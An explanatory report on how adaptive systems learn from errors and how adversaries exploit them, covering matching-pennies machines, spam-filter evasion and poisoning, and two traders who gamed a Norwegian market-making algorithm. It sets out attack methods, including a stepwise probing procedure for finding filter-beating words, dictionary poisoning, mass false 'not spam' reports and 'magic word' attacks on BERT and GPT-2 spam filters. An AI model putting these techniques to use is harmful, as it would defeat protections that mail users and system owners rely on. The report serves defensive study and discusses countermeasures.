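# How non-sentient adaptive systems learn from failures, and how adversaries exploit what they have learned

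## Systems that learn from errors without sentience, and how opponents read them

An adaptive system is a machine or program that changes what it does according to how its earlier actions turned out. Examples include mail filters, the parts of a processor that guess which instruction comes next, many pricing programs, and some AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Much of what these systems learn comes from mistakes. An outsider can study the procedure that turns a mistake into new behaviour, and anyone who wants the system to fail has a reason to do so.

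In this report, a learner is a non-sentient system that changes its behaviour according to the results of what it did before. An adversary is a person or program that benefits from the learner's errors and acts to cause or exploit them.

### The loop, and where the lesson goes

A learner acts, receives feedback (a complaint, a lost game, a sale), updates something it has stored, and acts again. The update rule is the procedure that turns feedback into changed behaviour, so a learner can learn from an error only if the error produces feedback for the rule to use. If an advertisement gets past a spam filter and nobody reports it, the filter will pass the same advertisement tomorrow.

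Adaptive systems can store what they learn from errors in several places. The simplest is a running count, such as how often a word has appeared in spam. Counts update immediately, and someone who can reconstruct them can predict what the system will do next. Neural networks store lessons in weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of weights, and engineers usually cannot identify which ones hold a particular lesson. Some language-model agents write a note in plain language after a failed attempt and read it before the next one. This leaves the weights unchanged, so deleting the note removes the lesson. A lesson may also be stored in a patch, a change that engineers make to stop a failure they have observed. In that case, the people who maintain the software do the learning, and the software learns nothing on its own.

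In this report, "non-sentient" means that a system's learning can be explained without assuming that the system has feelings. When a filter misses one advertisement and blocks the next, its counts and update rule account for the whole change. Philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether any current AI system feels anything, but the answer would not change the attacks and repairs described below, because an adversary only has to predict what the learner will do. The adversary looks for a response pattern, which is a regular link between what the learner encounters and what it does.

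### Evasion, poisoning and manipulation

Evasion means shaping an input so that the learner gets it wrong, without changing the learner itself. For example, a spammer might replace the letter "o" in a suspicious word with a zero to get past a filter. Poisoning means supplying false or selected data so that the learner's next update makes it worse. The spammer might fill spam with ordinary business words so that a filter trained on it starts to treat legitimate mail as suspicious.

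Manipulation means putting the learner into a state where its predictable response benefits the adversary. The data the learner receives can be true. For example, a customer who notices that a shop's program sends discount codes to people who abandon full baskets might abandon one to get a code. The program's record of what he did is accurate, and its response still benefits him.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Its index lists evasion only under the goal of making the system give wrong answers, and poisoning under both that goal and the goal of making the system unusable. The index has no separate entry for manipulation in the sense given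 above. The theory of this kind of manipulation comes mostly from the study of repeated games.

How much an adversary can do depends on what it can observe. At minimum, it sees outputs, such as whether a message arrived. A score such as "93 per cent likely to be spam" is more useful, because the sender can tell whether a small change helped even when the verdict stays the same. Timing can also reveal what a system has learned, since a component may handle an event faster if it has learned to predict it. If the code is published, the adversary can run a private copy and practise where the owner cannot see. But two copies of the same learner behave differently once they have learned from different data, so the adversary still has to find out, or control, what the target has learned from.

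### A machine that plays matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one face of a coin at the same time. The matcher wins a penny from the other player if the faces agree and loses a penny if they differ. A machine can play matcher by showing the same face again after a win and the other face after a loss. Game theorists call this rule win-stay, lose-shift.

Now suppose the opponent knows the rule and knows that the machine opens with heads.

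| Round | Machine | Opponent | Winner | Machine's next face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails | Opponent | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Heads | Opponent | Heads |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | Opponent | Tails |

This pattern continues for as long as the game does, because the machine always shows the face the opponent showed in the previous round. If the faces matched, the machine won and repeats its face. If they differed, it lost and switches to the opponent's. The opponent therefore sets the machine's coin one round ahead, which makes this a very pure case of manipulation. An opponent who didn't know the machine's opening move would lose at most one round because of it.

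The opponent can also work out the rule without being told. If the opponent assumes only that the machine has one fixed reaction to winning and one to losing, and that each is either to stay or to shift, there are four possible rules. Seeing what the machine does after one win and after one loss identifies the right one, so three rounds can be enough.

### What randomising buys and what it costs

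Suppose instead that the machine chooses at random, showing heads with probability p. An opponent who shows tails then gains an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 pennies a round, and one who shows heads gains 1 − 2p. Unless p is 1/2, one of these values is positive, so the opponent can profit. If p is 1/2, both are zero, and the opponent gains nothing on average from either choice. If the opponent also tosses a fair coin, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

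A player has to make each choice independently of the ones before it, as well as get the overall proportions right, because a capable opponent may detect and exploit any regularity (Zhou, 2016, *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*). The losing machine in the table showed heads half the time over any long run and still lost.

But a coin-tosser wins nothing on average either. Against an opponent who always shows heads, the win-stay, lose-shift machine would win every round after the first, while the coin-tosser would break even. Mixing the two strategies doesn't solve this, because the more the machine can win from a naive opponent, the more it can lose to an informed one. If the machine follows its rule with probability q and tosses a fair coin otherwise, then after the first round it gains an average of q pennies a round from the opponent who always shows heads and loses an average of q pennies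 a round to an opponent who knows the rule.

*Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (Arai, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which macaques played against computers that randomised their choices. The macaques ended up playing the same hand more than 90 per cent of the time, and the computers never exploited this habit.

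In games where one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, safe play can also forgo joint gains. Zhou considers rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of *a* for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Two players who randomise evenly among the three moves each average (1 + a)/3 per round, or about 1.67 if *a* is 4. Both can do better by playing more predictably. If one splits evenly between rock and scissors while the other always plays paper, they never tie, each wins half the rounds, and each averages 2.

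A coin-tosser has also stopped learning, since losing changes nothing about its next move. In matching pennies, though, a machine can keep learning and still be safe. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied learners with low regret, meaning that over many rounds they earn nearly as much as the best single move would have earned in hindsight. They proved that when the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same total, as they do here, no opponent can push such a learner noticeably below its equilibrium payoff in the long run. The win-stay, lose-shift machine falls far short of low regret, because showing heads in every round of the table would have won about half the time against the same sequence of coins. Its losses therefore come from its particular rule rather than from learning itself.

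The protection does not extend to every game. Many standard low-regret algorithms keep a running total of what each move has earned or would have earned, and rarely choose a move whose total has fallen clearly behind. An opponent who can work out those totals can predict the learner's next move, and can change the totals through its own moves. Deng and colleagues therefore treat the list of totals as a "state" that the opponent steers. They compare the opponent's results with the Stackelberg value, which is what the opponent would get by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the learner make its best reply. Under mild assumptions, an opponent can get arbitrarily close to that value against any low-regret learner. In some games it can do strictly better against learners that follow their totals, but only if the learner has at least three moves.

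*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) traces the opponent's extra profit to rounds in which the learner's accumulated totals from past play keep it on a move that is far from its best reply to the opponent's current play. A stricter kind of learner, which passes the hindsight test separately on the rounds in which it used each move, gives the opponent nothing beyond the Stackelberg value. These results may not carry over fully to real attacks. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) points out that most work on steering assumes the opponent knows the learner's payoffs, and a real adversary may have to guess them.

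### People have response patterns too

People can be predictable in this way too. The best-known evidence comes from *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, in which Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) recruited 360 students at Zhejiang University and divided them into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds. In every round a computer paired the six players at random, and afterwards each player saw both moves and her own payoff. The payoffs were real money, and the reward for a win ranged from 1.1 to 100 times the reward for a tie, depending on the group. Wang and colleagues set aside one group, at the lowest reward, in which all six players played only rock after 72 rounds.

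Overall, the remaining 354 players were close to the equilibrium of one third each, playing rock 36 per cent of the time, paper 33 per cent and scissors 32 per cent. But their moves depended on the result of the previous round. After a win, a player was considerably more likely to repeat the move than to switch to either of the other two. After a loss, in the groups where a win paid at least twice as much as a tie, players most often chose the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. For example, someone whose rock had just lost to paper tended to switch to scissors. The pennies machine also switches to the move that would have won, but it does so after every loss.

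These tendencies also showed up in whole groups. The mix of moves drifted from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again, completing a full turn every 30 to 55 rounds or so. Wang and colleagues fitted this with a model in which a player's next move depends only on whether she has just won, tied or lost. Using six response probabilities measured in the experiment, the model predicted between 0.017 and 0.035 turns per round at the five reward levels, against observed averages of 0.018 to 0.031. A rival model, in which the next move depends only on the player's own last move, predicted almost no turning. The first model reproduced the cycle without any measurement of what the students presumably felt when they lost.

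Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, found a similar habit in people playing against a computer that chose its moves at random. They were more likely to change their move after a loss or a draw, and after a loss they too tended to switch from rock to scissors. Because the computer played at random, this habit could not affect their chances of winning.

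The 2014 experiment was not designed to test whether an opponent can exploit such habits, since each player met a given opponent in only about one round in five. Arai and colleagues came closer to testing this by having 298 online volunteers each play 300 rounds against a small program, which predicted the next move from the last two moves on each side and updated itself after every round. On average the volunteers finished 15.4 wins behind, a modest deficit of about one round in twenty. The standard deviation was 28.1, so a fair number of people probably finished ahead. The true deficit may be slightly larger, because the researchers excluded players who answered very fast or repeated one move more than fifteen times in a row.

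The same experiment suggests why people are harder to predict than the pennies machine. Averaged over a whole game, most of the volunteers' response probabilities were near one third. Arai and colleagues argue that players follow one simple rule for a short time before switching to another, and that their results recovered sharply just after a switch, when what the program had most recently learned about them was out of date. If so, an opponent can predict people for short periods but has to notice when they switch rules.

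### What decides the contest

Four questions bring out the differences between one contest of this kind and another, and the pennies machine gives a plain answer to each.

A failure here meant losing a round, which is exactly what the machine's owner would care about. Many learners have to work from a stand-in for what the owner wants, such as a click or a complaint. The opponent chose which face to show, and so controlled all the feedback the machine received. The machine changed its move after every loss but never changed its rule, so the opponent had to work out the rule only once.

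A repair that stops one attack can expose a system to another. Suppose a machine plays matching pennies and wins when both coins show the same face. It repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss, so an opponent can beat it by alternating heads and tails. An engineer reverses the rule, and the machine now always plays the opposite of the opponent's last choice. It wins every round against the alternating opponent, so the repair passes the engineer's test. But if the opponent then plays heads every time, the machine plays tails every time and loses. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the current defence. Adversarial training, which trains a system on attacks that have beaten it, can leave the same kind of gap. Choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability would have stopped both attacks, but the machine would only break even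 on average.

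## Spam filters and the senders who retrain them

The engineer who repaired the pennies machine tested the repair only against the attack he had already seen. People who run spam filters face the same problem, and spammers also write much of the mail that their filters learn from. When a user marks a message as spam, the filter updates its counts for every word the spammer chose to put in it.

### Scoring a word, and relearning it

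In the early 2000s the standard learning filter used a method called naive Bayes. It starts from messages that users have labelled as spam or as good mail, and for each word it counts how many messages of each kind contain it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), give the formula by which SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, turned these counts into a score:

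score = (share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of good mail containing it)

A word's score is 0 if it occurs only in good mail, 1 if it occurs only in spam, and 0.5 if it is equally common in both. If "meeting" occurs in 200 of the filter's 1,000 good messages and 2 of its 1,000 spam messages, its score is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.2), or about 0.01, so the word is strong evidence of good mail.

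To judge a whole message, a naive Bayes filter starts from the overall odds of spam. For each word in the message, it multiplies those odds by the word's share in spam divided by its share in good mail. The method is "naive" because it assumes that, within each kind of mail, words turn up independently of one another. For "meeting" the multiplier is 1/100. Say that "refinance" occurs in 100 of the spam messages and only 1 of the good ones, so that its multiplier is 100. If we ignore all other words, a message with "refinance" in it has odds of 100 to 1 on being spam, and adding "meeting" brings the odds down to evens. (SpamBayes combines its scores by a different statistical test. It uses at most 150 words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and it has a third verdict, "unsure".)

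Now users report some new spam that contains "meeting", and the filter relearns.

| New spam containing "meeting" | Share of spam containing it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 20 messages | 22 of 1,020 | 0.10 |
| 300 messages | 302 of 1,300 | 0.54 |

After the first twenty reports, a message with both "refinance" and "meeting" has odds of about 11 to 1 on being spam, so a spammer can no longer disguise a message about refinancing by adding "meeting". But a colleague's message about a meeting to discuss refinancing contains the same two words and gets the same odds. After 300 reports, all of them correct, "meeting" is no longer a sign of good mail. The updates that help the filter catch disguised spam also make it worse at recognising legitimate mail, and a spammer can aim for either result.

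### Innocent words, and what the sender has to know

The programmer Paul Graham, who had done much to popularise these filters, thought in 2003 that they were succeeding against spam. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported a filtering rate of over 99.7 per cent and wrote that spammers could get past such a filter only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones. He had argued the year before that adding good words would be hard. The most helpful words are the names of a recipient's friends and family and the terms of her work, which differ from person to person and which a spammer has no way of finding out.

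In 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, tested whether added words could get spam past it. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message and gave the sender no feedback, and only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through. In the second, the sender used a web bug to learn which messages had arrived. A web bug is a remote image whose download shows the sender's server that someone has opened the message. Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 versions to one user and trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the versions that got through. This produced a small set of words that could carry a spam message past the first filter.

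Atwood's *POPFile vs. POPFile* describes this as an "evil" copy of the program beating the good one. Mail programs stopped loading remote images from strangers, a simple fix that had nothing to do with learning. Outlook Express blocked these images by default from Windows XP Service Pack 2. Graham-Cumming himself called the attack impractical, and 10,000 messages is a lot to send to one mailbox.

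In the same year, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) went to the other extreme and modelled spam filtering as a game against a sender who knows everything, including every probability the filter has learned. In one version, the sender loses one point for each added word and gains 20 for each spam message delivered, so it is worth adding up to 20 words to a message. The test mail came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. A plain naive Bayes filter missed 94 of them before the attack and all 481 after it.

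Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter designed to account for the attack. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages the sender could have turned into this one, and counts their probabilities as evidence that the message is spam. It missed 93 spam messages under attack, which matched the plain filter's performance before the attack. It blocked no good mail, whereas the plain filter had blocked two good messages. It avoided these errors because a suspicious-looking message with no disguise is more likely to be legitimate when senders always disguise their spam.

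The result depends on what information each side has. The filter is given the sender's costs and is designed on the assumption that the sender plays the best strategy against the old filter. The sender doesn't know that the filter has changed, and hasn't tampered with the filter's original training data. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), called such assumptions unrealistic and tested senders who knew much less.

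They used 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and trained two filters. One was naive Bayes. The other, a maximum entropy filter, also adds up a weight for each word, but training sets the weights directly to separate spam from good mail. Some of their senders had no contact with the filter and worked from public word lists. Others could send test messages and see the verdicts, which is all they needed for the following procedure:

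1. Take a message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks. Change the accepted message into the blocked one a word at a time until the verdict flips. The sender now has a message that is only just spam.
2. Add a dictionary word to that message and test it. If the filter accepts the result, the word is a good one. Remove it and try the next.
3. For a better list, repeat the tests with a known bad word added as well. Only the stronger good words will outweigh it.

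The table shows how many words each sender had to add to get half the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Sender's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pick words common in ordinary English and rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Test words, keep the first good ones | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Test words, keep the best ones | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

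The figures in the top row slightly overstate how well a real sender would do. They come from the most effective word list for each filter (Reuters news for naive Bayes, Usenet posts for maximum entropy), which a sender would not know in advance. Words picked at random from a dictionary made spam look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but a sender who could run tests needed far fewer words to defeat it. It had given some words very large weights, which improved its accuracy but also made it easier to defeat once the sender found those words. A filter's score on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against a sender who is probing it. In *Adversarial Learning*, a companion paper from the same year, Lowd and Meek treat probing as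 a general problem and give efficient ways to reverse-engineer any filter that adds up weights.

### Retraining as the repair

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found only frequent retraining effective. They disguised the spam among 5,000 messages with words from the senders' lists, added those messages to the training data with extra weight, and tested the retrained filters on another 5,000. Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63 to 87 per cent less spam when senders used the lists, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99 per cent less. After retraining, neither filter blocked noticeably less spam than it had before any attack.

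The recovery is impressive, but the retrained filters were tested on the same word lists they had just learned from, and the weight given to the new messages was whatever had worked best on the test data. Lowd and Meek did not probe the retrained filters for new words, as an adaptive attacker would. They openly assumed, and hoped, that a filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

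Dalvi and colleagues had already simulated a sender and a filter that keep adapting to each other. The sender adds the most effective good words to its spam, and the retrained filter stops treating them as good because they are now common in spam. The sender then switches to other words. The old ones disappear from spam, the filter treats them as good again after the next round of training, and the sender goes back to them. The filter's results alternated between two levels for as long as the simulation ran. This was probably due in part to the set-up, because each new model learned only from the latest round of mail. A filter that kept its older mail would still have the earlier spam in its counts.

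In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008), who had worked on filters for several years, wrote that machine learning had degenerated into a game of cat and mouse between spammers and filter authors. He and others had expected learning filters to end this game because they adapted to new spam.

### Spam written for the filter to learn from

The spammers described so far want their messages delivered, and the filter's owner retrains it to stop them, whereas a poisoner wants the filter to be retrained. Graham-Cumming describes an early experiment from 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

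He also tried a method of his own, on a filter that automatically learned from every message according to its own verdict. He sent it spam messages whose whole text was one random eight-letter word. Each one added to the total amount of spam without adding to the count for any real spam word, so every real spam word came to look rarer in spam than it was. It worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 ordinary spam messages delivered out of 3,417. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat. (He also noticed that companies selling non-Bayesian filters tended to say that poisoning worked, while sellers of Bayesian ones said that it didn't.)

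Small details of a filter's update rule can affect how much poisoned data an attack needs. SpamBayes counts a word once per message, but POPFile counts every occurrence, so one message that repeats a word a thousand times adds a thousand to that word's count. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) shows how a spammer could use this to get mail delivered.

Experiments by Nelson and colleagues suggest that poisoning is much easier than Graham-Cumming thought. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection built around the email archive of the energy company Enron. Their attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and the filter's owner correctly labels all the attacker's messages as spam. The attacker wants good mail to go missing so that the user switches the filter off.

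The attacker sends spam that contains a whole dictionary. In SpamBayes, adding one word to a message doesn't change the score of any other word, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best by including every possible word. Nelson and colleagues tested an English dictionary of 98,568 words and, separately, the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, which include slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages built from the Usenet list in the training data, about 1 per cent of the total, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of good mail.

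The score formula helps explain why 1 per cent was enough. A word that occurs in 50 of the 5,000 good messages and 5 of the 5,000 spam messages has a score of 0.09, which rises to 0.68 after 101 dictionary messages. A word as common in good mail as "meeting" was in the earlier example would rise only from 0.01 to 0.10. The attack has little effect on the most common signs of good mail, but it turns many rarer ones into signs of spam. The attacker's share of the words is also much larger than its share of the messages, because the attack messages are enormous. At 2 per cent of the messages, the Usenet attack contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

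An attacker can also try to block one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contains words the bid is likely to use. When the attacker guessed 30 per cent of the words correctly, the filter classified 60 per cent of the target messages differently. This figure is rough because there were only 20 target messages.

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. Before the filter learns from a new message, the owner trains one small trial filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one. If the second makes clearly more mistakes on 50 test messages, averaged over five trials, the owner rejects the new message. Adding any dictionary message reduced the number of good messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these two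 figures caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested that the defence might be worth building in. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar by instinct when training his filter by hand.

This was a small preliminary test, and the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is not wide. An attacker who knew about the cut-off could try spreading the dictionary over more messages so that each did less harm, but the experiment did not include such an attacker. The defence also failed against spam aimed at one future message. A bigger test would not necessarily change that, because the owner looks for damage on mail that has already arrived, which does not include the rival's bid.

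They also tried moving the cut-off scores for "spam" and "unsure" to suit the poisoned data. This stopped the filter from labelling good mail as spam, but it then labelled nearly all the spam "unsure", even when the attacker supplied only 1 per cent of the messages.

### False reports at Gmail

Nelson's attacker could not get spam labelled as good mail, and the researchers noted that an attacker who could would be more powerful. Large mail services give every user this ability through a "not spam" button. Chatbots that learn from users' ratings have a similar weakness. In the earlier example, "refinance" had a score of 0.99. If a spammer opens accounts, sends them 100 messages containing the word and reports each one as not spam, the score drops to 0.52, because the formula doesn't factor in who made the report.

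Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to throw off Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that poisoning happens outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence of how well it works, because Bursztein doesn't give the number of false reports or say how much spam got through as a result.

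He recommends three safeguards for retraining. The owner can limit how much of the training data comes from any one user or internet address, for example by giving each additional report from the same user less weight. The owner can also run the new filter silently beside the old one on the same traffic and look at where they disagree. Finally, the new filter should pass a test on a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages before it goes into service.

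Of these defences, only the limit on each user makes poisoning more expensive, and only while accounts are hard to get. Bursztein describes busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses, which he attributes largely to such limits. The fixed test set has the same weakness as the defence for SpamBayes, because it can reveal damage only to the kinds of mail that someone thought to include.

Besides retraining, Gmail combines a reputation system with several different classifiers, so a message has to get past all of them. Senders kept looking for gaps. One discovered that when an email contained the same attachment part several times, Gmail displayed only the last. He used the old trick of adding good words, filling an invisible first part with the names of reputable websites.

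### Senders with language models

Bursztein's account is from 2018, and Google may have changed its methods since. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about senders' behaviour. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, estimated that by April 2025 language models wrote at least 51 per cent of the spam in their data, and about 14 per cent of the messages that impersonate business contacts to steal money. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, describes theirs as the first academic study to measure this.

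The data came from the security company Barracuda, whose *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that the researchers trained detectors to recognise machine-written text, on the assumption that the earliest messages in the collection had human authors. The estimate therefore depends on how accurate the detectors are. It also measures only how much spam is machine-written, not how much spam reaches anyone.

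Hao and colleagues found signs that senders use language models to polish their text and to write several versions of the same message. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that attackers test different wordings against each other. Both practices could weaken a filter that learns from word counts. Such a filter can learn to recognize a thousand copies with the same wording from a few reports, but it learns less from each report when every copy is worded differently. The link, the sending address and the product are harder to vary, though. Hao's co-author Asaf Cidon told Shein that machine-written spam is not a cause for worry as long as it remains text.

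Language models may do more to weaken Graham's argument that spammers can't know which words are innocent for each recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. A program searched the web for each person's email address and used what it found to write them a tailored message. People clicked on these messages almost three times as often as on generic ones, and the tailoring cost very little. The experiment measured clicks, so it doesn't show that such messages get past filters more easily. But the details that make a message convincing, such as the names of colleagues or projects, are the sort of words Graham expected spammers not to know.

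Filters built on language models are also vulnerable to the good-word attack. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters based on BERT and GPT-2, two older and fairly small models. Both were right almost 99 per cent of the time on ordinary mail from the Enron collection. The researchers then found "magic words", eleven of them for the Enron mail. In the worst cases, adding such words or sentences left the filters unable to flag any spam. The attack worked best at the start of a message. The large services use bigger models and other methods as well, so these results don't show that they would fail in the same way.

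### When the adversary supplies part of the data

Retraining works well against a trick that spammers are already using, provided that the labels are right. Lowd and Meek's filters recovered almost completely by learning from mail that the attacker had written. Retraining gains the owner time, since the sender has to pay for another round of probing. Whether that is worth the sender's money depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. As Lowd and Meek point out, sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

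This favors giving each user a personal filter, which would also make the good words different for everyone. But a personal filter learns from little mail, so it is easier to poison. It took 300 messages to make "meeting" neutral in a filter trained on 2,000. It would take 300,000 in a shared filter trained on a million good messages and a million spam messages, if the word appeared in each at the same rate as before. A big service can also notice when a few accounts send an unusual number of reports.

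A large training set protects rare words much less. Suppose the name of a small company occurs in 50 of the million good messages and in none of the spam. An attacker who gets 100 spam messages containing the name into the training data raises its score from 0 to 0.67. Those messages are a tiny share of the data, are correctly labeled, and would hardly affect results on a general test set. The company's mail might still get through because of its other words and its sending address, which is a good reason for a filter to rely on more than the text that a sender can write.

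## A pricing algorithm that two day traders learned to predict

In late 2007 two Norwegian day traders targeted a program that quoted share prices on the Oslo Stock Exchange. It was easier to probe than a spam filter. A spammer has to find a way to learn which of his test messages arrived, but anyone who watched the orders on the exchange could see how the program responded to each trade.

The program belonged to Timber Hill, a broker that specialised in automated trading and was part of the American firm Interactive Brokers. It acted as a market maker, offering all day to buy a share and to sell it at a slightly higher price. A market maker earns the difference between the two prices, called the spread. If it buys a share at 99 kroner and sells it at 101, it makes 2 kroner.

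A market maker that never moved its prices would soon lose money to people who knew more than it did. Raising both prices after somebody buys is a reasonable rule, since a purchase is some evidence that the share is worth more than the asking price. A purchase of 1,000 shares is stronger evidence than a purchase of 10, but Timber Hill's program seems to have ignored the difference. The fullest account is the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012). The two traders, who did not know each other, independently noticed that in some rarely traded shares the program moved both its prices after a trade of any size, even when the buyer had taken only part of what was on offer, and they guessed that they were dealing with a computer.

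### One large purchase and several small ones

The trader first bought a fairly large lot of shares at the program's asking price, and the program raised both its bid and its asking price. He then bought a few more shares at the new asking price. The program withdrew the rest of its offer and raised both prices again. He repeated the small purchases until the program's bid was well above what he had paid for the large lot, then sold everything back to it. The program lowered its prices as he sold, so the last shares fetched less than the first.

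The figures below are invented. In this example, the program offers to buy or sell up to 1,000 shares at a time and moves both its buying and selling prices by 1 krone after any trade.

| Trader's action | Price per share | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 99 | 101 |
| Buys 1,000 | 101 | 100 | 102 |
| Buys 10, five times | 102, 103, 104, 105, 106 | 105 | 107 |
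| Sells 1,000 | 105 | 104 | 106 |
| Sells 50 | 104 | 103 | 105 |

He has paid 106,200 kroner and received 110,200, a profit of 4,000. He bought the 50 extra shares for 5,200 kroner and sold them for the same amount, so pushing up the price of the other 1,000 cost him nothing. If the program had moved its prices in proportion to the size of the trade, by 1 krone per 1,000 shares, the small purchases would have raised them by only 0.05 kroner in all. He would have lost about 1,100 kroner, mostly to the spread.

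The traders also used the method in reverse, selling a large lot, pushing the price down with small sales and then buying the shares back. The method worked only in shares that few other people were trading, because another buyer or seller could break the pattern. For the same reason they had to be quick. A whole sequence often took only a few minutes, and they still lost money sometimes.

The traders manipulated the program in the same sense as the shopper who abandons a basket to get a discount code. They really bought the shares, and the program recorded each purchase correctly, so they fed it no false data.

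### What it earned, and who noticed

The judgment leaves out the men's names, but the press had identified them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. The lawyer and the sums show which defendant is which. Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 cases between 21 November 2007 and 31 March 2008, which brought in 243,000 kroner before brokerage fees, or about 5,800 a case. Larsen's 30 cases, between 9 January and 14 March 2008, brought in 156,442 kroner, or about 5,200 a case. The police counted more than 2,200 transactions in three companies, according to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*. If they were counting the same trades, each case involved about thirty on average.

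The exchange noticed the trading pattern before Timber Hill took any action that the court recorded. Its surveillance software raised several alarms, staff discussed the pattern repeatedly from December, and in February the exchange assigned a case officer. On 14 March 2008 the price of one of the shares, Odfjell B, swung so much that the head of surveillance halted trading. Larsen later said that his trouble began when he was "bored in Florida" and placed some larger trades than usual, according to a Financial Times report that AmCham Norway reprinted as *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*.

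The small purchases were a clue that the buyers did not simply want the shares. Someone who did would have bought everything on offer at the lower price before paying a higher one, but these buyers kept leaving most of the cheaper shares behind. Expert witnesses told the court that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would have understood it and changed his behaviour.

### Did the program learn anything?

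The algorithm's code is not public, so nobody outside the firm can say for certain whether it learned from its losses. It changed its prices according to how its last offer had turned out, which makes it a very simple learner, much like the pennies machine that switches after a loss. But there is no sign that losing money ever changed its rule for moving prices, and both traders used the same trick for months.

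Judge Tønder stressed this in his dissent. He argued that a human trader would soon have realised he could not go on dealing this way, because he would be losing all the time. The program could not correct its mistake, which lasted until the people responsible for the program discovered it. Judge Webster, writing for the majority, mentioned that Timber Hill had stopped adjusting its price at every trade regardless of volume. She gave no date or details, but the change looks like a patch by the firm's staff.

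Larsen kept trading after the patch, and told the Financial Times in 2012 that he was still beating trading programs. He said the bank UBS had recently sold him some cheap shares because someone had forgotten to set a minimum price in one of its programs. UBS asked him to reverse the trade, and he declined.

### Is it a crime to exploit a predictable program?

In October 2010 Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave Veiby a 120-day suspended sentence and Larsen a 90-day one, and ordered them to give up 165,000 and 105,000 kroner respectively. A court of appeal acquitted them a year later. The prosecutors appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittal on 2 May 2012 by three votes to two.

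Norwegian law counted as manipulation any trade likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and any trade that secured an artificial price, even if the trader did not intend to manipulate. The judges of Norway's Supreme Court agreed that the trades met both descriptions. The appeal court had thought an artificial price must last for some time, but the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2011 that one second could be enough.

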